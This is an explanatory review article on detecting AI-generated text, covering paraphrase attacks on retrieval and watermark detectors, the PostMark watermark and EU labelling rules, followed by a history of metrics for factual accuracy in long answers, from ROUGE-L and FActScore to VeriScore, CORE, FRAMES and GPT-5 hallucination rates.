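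The limit also applies to one text at a time. Other researchers objected in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) that longer texts, or several texts from one source, make detection easier. Even if TV is 0.2 for a single post, it is at least 0.96 for 200 independent posts from an account that is either entirely human or entirely automated. This helps a social network looking for bots more than a teacher checking one essay.

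Krishna and colleagues instead objected that their defence "directly contradicts" the impossibility result, because a database search does not depend on how good the generated text is. Their results support the claim about text quality, since BM25 did almost as well on GPT-3.5 as on the much weaker GPT2-XL. If a future model wrote exactly like a person, a detector that saw only the text could do no better than guess, but the provider could still look the text up in its database.

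Retrieval does not strictly contradict the theorem, however, because the theorem concerns detectors that judge a text by itself, and a search uses information from outside the text. The theorem is true but sets no useful limit on retrieval. The limit is similarly weak for watermarks, which add a pattern that ordinary writing lacks. Sadasivan et al. acknowledge that their bound can be close to 1 for a watermarked model.

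Retrieval can still fail. Sadasivan and colleagues stored 1,000 AI-written news passages of about 300 tokens and paraphrased them repeatedly with DIPPER. The search found almost all of them after one rewrite but fewer than about 60% after five. The database was tiny, so retrieval would presumably do worse with a full-sized one. The same kind of attack cut detection of the green-list watermark to below 20%.

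Krishna and his coauthors had dismissed repeated paraphrasing in a footnote to their paper because they expected the meaning to drift too far. The test results only partly support this. Human judges gave 70.4% of the rewrites a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving content, averaged over all five rounds, and 61.4% in the fifth. The 77% in the introduction to the paper reporting these ratings does not match its table. In a separate test, a language model answered questions from the rewritten passages with 95.5% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 97% from the originals. Most individual facts therefore survive, but nearly four in ten of the final rewrites differ from the original in ways the judges thought significant. A spammer might accept these changes, but a student would need to check the essay against the original.

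The database can also lead to false accusations. If a malicious teacher asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the provider stores the paraphrase, and a later search flags the original. This worked every time in Sadasivan's test. Comparing the date of the stored output with the submission date would expose some of these cases, but it would not help an honest student who had asked the model to correct the grammar of a draft before handing it in.

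In 2023 Krishna said that existing detectors "are not useful in their current state" because they were so easy to evade. He and his co-authors thought even a 1% false positive rate was probably too high in practice. They presented retrieval as a proof of concept and hoped that providers would eventually use it alongside watermarks and classifiers. Classifiers work on any company's text, but paraphrasing can make them less accurate too. Perrone and Romano cite a test in which classifiers lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy when ChatGPT's answers had been translated, summarised or paraphrased.

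### PostMark

A year later, Krishna worked on a watermark designed to survive paraphrasing. Yapei Chang of the University of Massachusetts led the project, which the team presented at EMNLP 2024, a language-processing conference. Ordinary watermarks alter a model's logits while it generates text, but companies are reluctant to share logits because they fear competitors will copy their models. *POSTMARK* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) instead adds the watermark to the finished text, so a third party could do it without the logits.

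PostMark starts with a secret table of 3,266 common words, each paired at random with a vector. To watermark a text, it computes a vector for the text's meaning, finds the words whose secret vectors are closest to it, and drops those that fit the subject badly. A second model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then rewrites the text to include the remaining words. At the standard setting, there are 12% as many of these words as there are words in the text, or 36 for a 300-word text.

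To check a text, the detector repeats the calculation and counts how many of the listed words, or close synonyms, appear. A paraphrase has nearly the same meaning as the original, so it should produce nearly the same list. Paraphrasing removes some of the inserted words, but enough of them often remain to detect the text.

PostMark detected 99.4% of GPT-4's continuations of Wikipedia passages before paraphrasing and 59.4% after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them sentence by sentence. The detection rate of the only other method tested that works without logits fell from 99.4% to 1.4%. The table shows detection rates after paraphrasing for text from the other models, at a 1% false positive rate. Unigram is a variant of the green-list watermark that uses the same green list for every token.

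| Model and task | PostMark | Unigram | Green-list watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia | 63.5% | 93.4% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, questions | 72.5% | 79.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Wikipedia | 46.4% | 41.4% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, questions | 65.7% | 31.8% | 19.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Wikipedia | 69.2% | 56.0% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, questions | 56.4% | 41.2% | 23.6% |
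| OPT-1.3B, news | 67.2% | 77.2% | 40.8% |

Unigram did better than PostMark on Llama 3 8B and OPT-1.3B, which were not trained to follow instructions, but PostMark did better on the models that were. The results on instruction-trained models are more relevant because most people use models of this kind. Instruction training concentrates probability on fewer next tokens, which leaves a logit-based watermark less room to favour green ones. An attacker who can query Unigram's detector can also discover the green list by submitting one word repeated many times, and Unigram made Llama 3 8B's text very repetitive.

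PostMark is more robust to paraphrasing when it adds more words. With insertions equal to 6% of the text's length, the detection rate after paraphrasing was 20.8%. It rose to 82.8% with 20% insertions and 98% with 30%. Over the same range, the share of watermarked texts that GPT-4 Turbo judged at least as good as the originals fell from 84% to 55%.

Those judgments may be too favourable, because models used as judges can give longer texts higher ratings. At the standard setting, PostMark lengthened GPT-4's outputs from 301 to 507 tokens on average. Some of the extra text consists of new claims. In a passage about an air force commander, for example, the second model added that "his attention to detail was evident in every aspect of the unit's operations", which nothing in the original supported.

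The team therefore measured factual accuracy with FActScore, which checks the claims in generated biographies against Wikipedia. PostMark reduced the share of supported claims from 40.2% to 37.3%. Unigram and the green-list watermark reduced it by about as much, to 37.2% and 37.8%. With only 100 biographies per method, the differences between the watermarks mean little.

Watermarking 500 outputs of about 300 tokens with PostMark cost $18.50, or 3.7 cents each. That is about 1.2 cents per 100 tokens; the paper's figure of $1.20 is a hundred times too high. At 3.7 cents each, watermarking a billion outputs would cost about $37 million. A version built from open models has no API fees and was nearly as robust, with 52.1% detection after paraphrasing. Chang and colleagues did not test repeated paraphrasing but expected it to weaken PostMark.

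The paper's introduction cites Krishna's 2023 paper to support the claim that watermarks tend to be the most effective and robust way to detect AI text. In Krishna's paper, watermarking was the most robust of the existing methods, but retrieval was far better at detecting paraphrased text.

Newer watermarks that work through the logits are also harder to remove, at least with simple attacks. In *WorldMark* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), replacing words with synonyms cut the green-list watermark's detection rate from 98.75% to 67.75%, while the paper's best design still had a rate of about 95%. The tests used the small OPT-1.3B model, and replacing words with synonyms is a milder attack than paraphrasing whole sentences.

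### Watermarks and the law in late 2026

Google built its SynthID watermark into its Gemini models and released the text version for other developers to use, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*. SynthID slightly adjusts the probabilities of possible next tokens where Google judges that this will not harm the text.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date and since 2 December to older ones, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains.

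A voluntary code gives companies one way to show that they comply. Independent experts, chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, drafted the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Its signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and provide a detector for the watermark. They may restrict text detection to verified experts, including schools and universities, because the results can mislead. The European Commission (2026) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that users don't have to try each company's detector in turn.

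The code treats stored outputs as optional. It says that logging may suit text but is not enough by itself, so signatories have no duty to offer the kind of search Krishna proposed. Its privacy rules would also weaken such a search. Krishna's team wanted to store prompts along with outputs to catch users who generate an essay in small pieces, but the code limits these logs to outputs. It also lets users control what the provider logs and for how long, so a student who planned to cheat could presumably keep the essay out of the database.

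## Measuring whether long answers are accurate

In 2021, Krishna found that the usual way of scoring long answers barely distinguished good ones from bad ones. FActScore, which the PostMark team used to test its watermark, came out in 2023.

### Scoring answers by shared words

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system to answer questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For each question, the system found seven Wikipedia passages and wrote a paragraph with those passages as input. It ranked first on a public leaderboard that combined a score for the search with a ROUGE-L score for the answer. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with one written by a person.

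The researchers then swapped the retrieved passages for random ones. The ROUGE-L score fell only slightly, from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers preferred the answers written with the retrieved passages 40% of the time and those written with random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. The system was evidently answering from what it had learned in training, and its search added little.

When people checked 300 of the validation questions, which should have been new to the system, at least 81% had a paraphrase in the training set. The researchers saw this overlap as a major reason the system could ignore its passages. Yet the system scored no higher on those questions (24.3) than on the others (24.8), so either the overlap mattered less than it seems or ROUGE-L could not capture its effect.

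The second explanation is plausible, because ROUGE-L had obvious faults. An answer that just repeated the question five times scored 20.0, more than two published systems (16.1 and 18.5). The longest human answer to each question scored only 21.2 against other human answers, below the system's 24.4, but people preferred that human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%. A question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers with few words in common.

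Human judgement also had problems. Most of the volunteers were computer science graduate students. They needed about two minutes to compare each pair of answers and often knew too little about the topic to say which was correct. They also said the system's answers were fluent but tended to stray off topic.

To keep generated text from straying, Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) next trained RankGen, a model that scores how well a continuation fits the text before it. They trained it to give high scores to true continuations and low scores to two kinds of wrong ones. Some were passages from elsewhere in the same document, which read well but do not follow on. Others came from a language model and were on topic but could be repetitive or false. Another model writes several candidates at a time, and RankGen picks the best. English teachers and writers compared 200 pairs of texts, and in 74.5%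 of them a majority preferred RankGen's choice to ordinary random sampling. Generation took 5.9 seconds with RankGen instead of 0.8. A continuation that fits its opening can still be false, and some of the judges noticed factual errors in RankGen's output.

### Judging one clause at a time

Checking facts still required human evaluators, but few researchers used them. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on computer-written summaries of 150 words or more. In 73% of the papers, nobody had evaluated the long summaries by hand. In most of the others, evaluators gave each summary a single overall rating.

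LongEval, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the EACL conference, recommends judging summaries clause by clause. Annotators marked whether the source document supported each clause, and a summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The researchers compared these scores with single overall ratings of the same 120 summaries, with three annotators per summary. On SQuALITY, a set of science fiction stories with plot summaries, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 points with overall ratings to 6.8 with clause-by-clause scoring, on a 100-point scale. On biomedical articles it fell from 11.8 to 7.3.

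Averaging accounts for some of that drop, since random errors in many small judgements partly cancel out. The overall ratings for SQuALITY also came from an earlier study with different annotators. But both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, and the clause scores gave narrower margins of error for the same number of summaries.

Annotators can save time by judging a random half of the clauses. The resulting order of the summaries matched the order from judging every clause with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At those values, about 89 to 94 of every 100 pairs of summaries are in the same order. The paper's abstract gives only the 0.89 figure. Annotators also disagreed more when they judged half the clauses, and the standard deviation between them rose by 30 to 40%.

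### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to text that has no single source document. Krishna led the work with Sewon Min of the University of Washington. The method divides an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three such facts: she was Polish, she was a physicist, and she won two Nobel Prizes.

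For an answer *y* with a list of atomic facts *A*, and a chosen knowledge source *C*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines to answer do not count.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. The researchers chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Equal weighting, which comes from LongEval, is the hardest to defend, since a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged in LongEval that some clauses matter more than others, but thought it difficult to define importance consistently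 across subjects and readers.

In the human study, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of the facts in each biography, and others checked the facts against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. These were the results in 2023:

| System | FActScore | Prompts answered | Facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 99.5% | 26.3 |
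| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 85.8% | 34.7 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 90.7% | 40.8 |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search the web. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start.

PerplexityAI's score is low partly because the formula counts irrelevant facts as unsupported, and PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results. Without those facts it would have scored roughly 85%. Unsupported facts are not always false. When the researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, but five were matters of opinion and three were the annotators' mistakes. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences had one and so did 37.6% of its unsupported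 sentences.

### How accurate the automatic version is

Checking a biography by hand costs $4, which is expensive for thousands of them, so the team automated the process. InstructGPT lists the atomic facts, a search finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model reads them and answers "True or False?" for each fact. Some versions add a masking test, which hides each token of the fact in turn and has a second model estimate how likely that token is. In those versions, a fact counts as supported only if it passes both checks.

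The paper's abstract gives an error rate of less than 2%. The table shows by how many percentage points each version's score differed from the human score.

| Version | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA with masking test | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT with masking test | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Random labels | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |

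No version was within two points on all three systems. The claim holds only for someone who picks the best version for each system, which requires already knowing the human scores.

Another weakness of this error rate is that it can be small even when many judgements are wrong, because the mistakes can cancel out. In the last row, labelling every fact by coin toss gives a score of about 50%, which is within 8.3 points of the human score for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The researchers found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than LLaMA with the masking test did, but most of ChatGPT's mistakes were in the same direction, so its totals were further off.

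The automatic versions are better at ranking models. The team used two of them, LLaMA with the masking test and ChatGPT without it, to score 6,500 biographies written by 12 models and by people. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99.

Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, replaced the commercial models with open ones and again found a correlation above 0.99 with the original scores. But GPT-4 scored 73.1% with ChatGPT as the judge, 59.9% with LLaMA and the masking test, and 50.1% with the open models. FActScores from different judges are therefore not comparable, and a score means little unless the judge is named.

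### Short answers, padding and claims nobody can check

FActScore measures factual precision but does not measure how much an answer covers. A biography with five facts, all supported by Wikipedia, scores 100%, while one with 30 facts, 21 of them supported, scores only 70%. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models, both scored around 40%, but Vicuna's biographies had about 46 facts each and Alpaca's about 17. Min and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and recommended reporting the number of facts and the share of unanswered prompts alongside the score.

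Wei and colleagues addressed coverage in 2024 with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, an automatic checker that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Their measure, F1@*K*, combines precision with recall. If an answer makes *n* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

*P* = *S*/*n*, *R* = *S*/*K* (at most 1), and F1@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

*K* is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on recall. With *K* = 30, the long biography in the example scores 0.70 and the short one 0.29. With *K* = 5, the long one scores 0.82 and the short one 1.00. Choosing *K* therefore amounts to deciding how long a good answer should be. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact at *K* = 64 but 66.4 at *K* = 178. In the same results, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at *K* = 64 because it made fewer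 claims.

Another objection is that many of the answers people ask for contain statements nobody can check. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted "claims" such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It also split one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, which gave that sentence extra weight. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences to determine what words like "he" refer to. Three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

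VeriScore searches Google for each claim and uses F1@*K*, with *K* set to the median number of claims across the models tested. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models are in the test. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts the inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a model can score low because the search failed rather than because the model was wrong. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge.

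Padding is harder to prevent. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model to state something obviously true about a footballer and repeat it in different words. The output described him as a professional player, part of a squad and a player in a league. Models trained to write like this can exceed 80% factual precision while conveying almost nothing. F1@*K* does not prevent this, because thirty rewordings of one true statement would also get a perfect recall score.

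Before anyone checks the claims, CORE discards any that another selected claim already implies. It also weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person, so "He is famous" counts for little and "he joined AC Milan" for more. The weighting relaxes the assumption that all facts matter equally, although a surprising fact may still be unimportant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses the same problem for coverage, with a measure of recall that accounts for importance.

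### Automatic raters and questions that need a search

All these measures depend on a language model's judgement, and Krishna's later work at Google includes an attempt to train models that judge better. For *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) collected 5.3 million human judgements from earlier studies, including FActScore's, and turned them into 102 tasks with written instructions. One task is to decide whether a news article supports everything in a summary. They fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Google model on the collection and named the result FLAMe.

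On RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers, a version of FLAMe with some extra training scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o. FLAMe models beat the commercial judges on 8 of 12 benchmarks, and their judgments depended less on an answer's length or on which answer came first. The commercial judges are now old, so the more lasting result may be that existing human ratings, many of them from small studies, were enough to train a judge that could compete with much better-known models.

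FRAMES tests whether a system can find the facts it needs, which the 2021 system had only appeared to do. Satyapriya Krishna of Harvard led the project as an intern at Google DeepMind, and Kalpesh Krishna co-hosted the internship. In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) had people write 824 questions that each require 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles to answer. One asks who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won for best actor.

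Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of the questions correctly from memory and 47.4% when given four articles from a single BM25 search. The researchers then had it plan its own searches, with five rounds of five queries, and accuracy rose to 66%. With all the right articles supplied, it reached 72.9%, so planned searching closed almost four fifths of the gap between that score and its score from memory. Most of the remaining errors were on questions that involved arithmetic, tables or a final step such as converting a year to Roman numerals.

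In 2021, random passages did almost as well as relevant ones. But retrieval made a large difference on FRAMES, partly because the questions are hard to answer from memory and partly because each has one short correct answer that a judge can check. The automatic judge agreed with people 96% of the time, but FRAMES doesn't measure errors in the rest of a long answer. Researchers still use it to test systems that search the web, including *EigentSearch-Q+* (2026).

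### Results in 2025 and 2026

Factual accuracy has improved a great deal since the 2023 study, though not steadily. The charts for OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) include error rates on FActScore's biographies. According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 3.7% of its claims wrong with web browsing off, compared with 24.2% for the earlier reasoning model o3 and 5.6% for the still older GPT-4o. With browsing on, GPT-5's rate fell to 1.0% and o3's to 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

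These figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3% in 2023, because the judges differ. They also leave out how many facts each biography contained. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* does better on this point, with results for real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
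| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 gave slightly fewer correct claims per answer than o3 but only about a third as many wrong ones, so saying less does not fully explain its precision. Its error rate was still more than four times as high in real conversations as on biographies with browsing on. Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are probably easy. Song and colleagues had similarly found that a model's score on one kind of task did not reliably predict its score on another.

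Academic references are harder to get right. A *Nature* report, excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, describes a test in which GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong. That was half as many errors as GPT-4o made, but still far too many for a literature review.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5. *Thomson* (2026) describes two tests in use in 2026 that separate abilities a single FActScore combines. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions that a model must answer from memory or decline to answer. Its F1 score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct, so wrong guesses and declining too often both lower it. A model that gets 500 right, gets 100 wrong and skips 400 scores 62.5%, while one that attempts every question and gets 550 right scores 55%.

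FACTS Grounding instead supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and tests whether the document supports everything in a long answer. The 860 items cover medicine, law, finance, retail and technology. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judge the answers, which presumably reduces the bias from any one model rating its own writing too highly.
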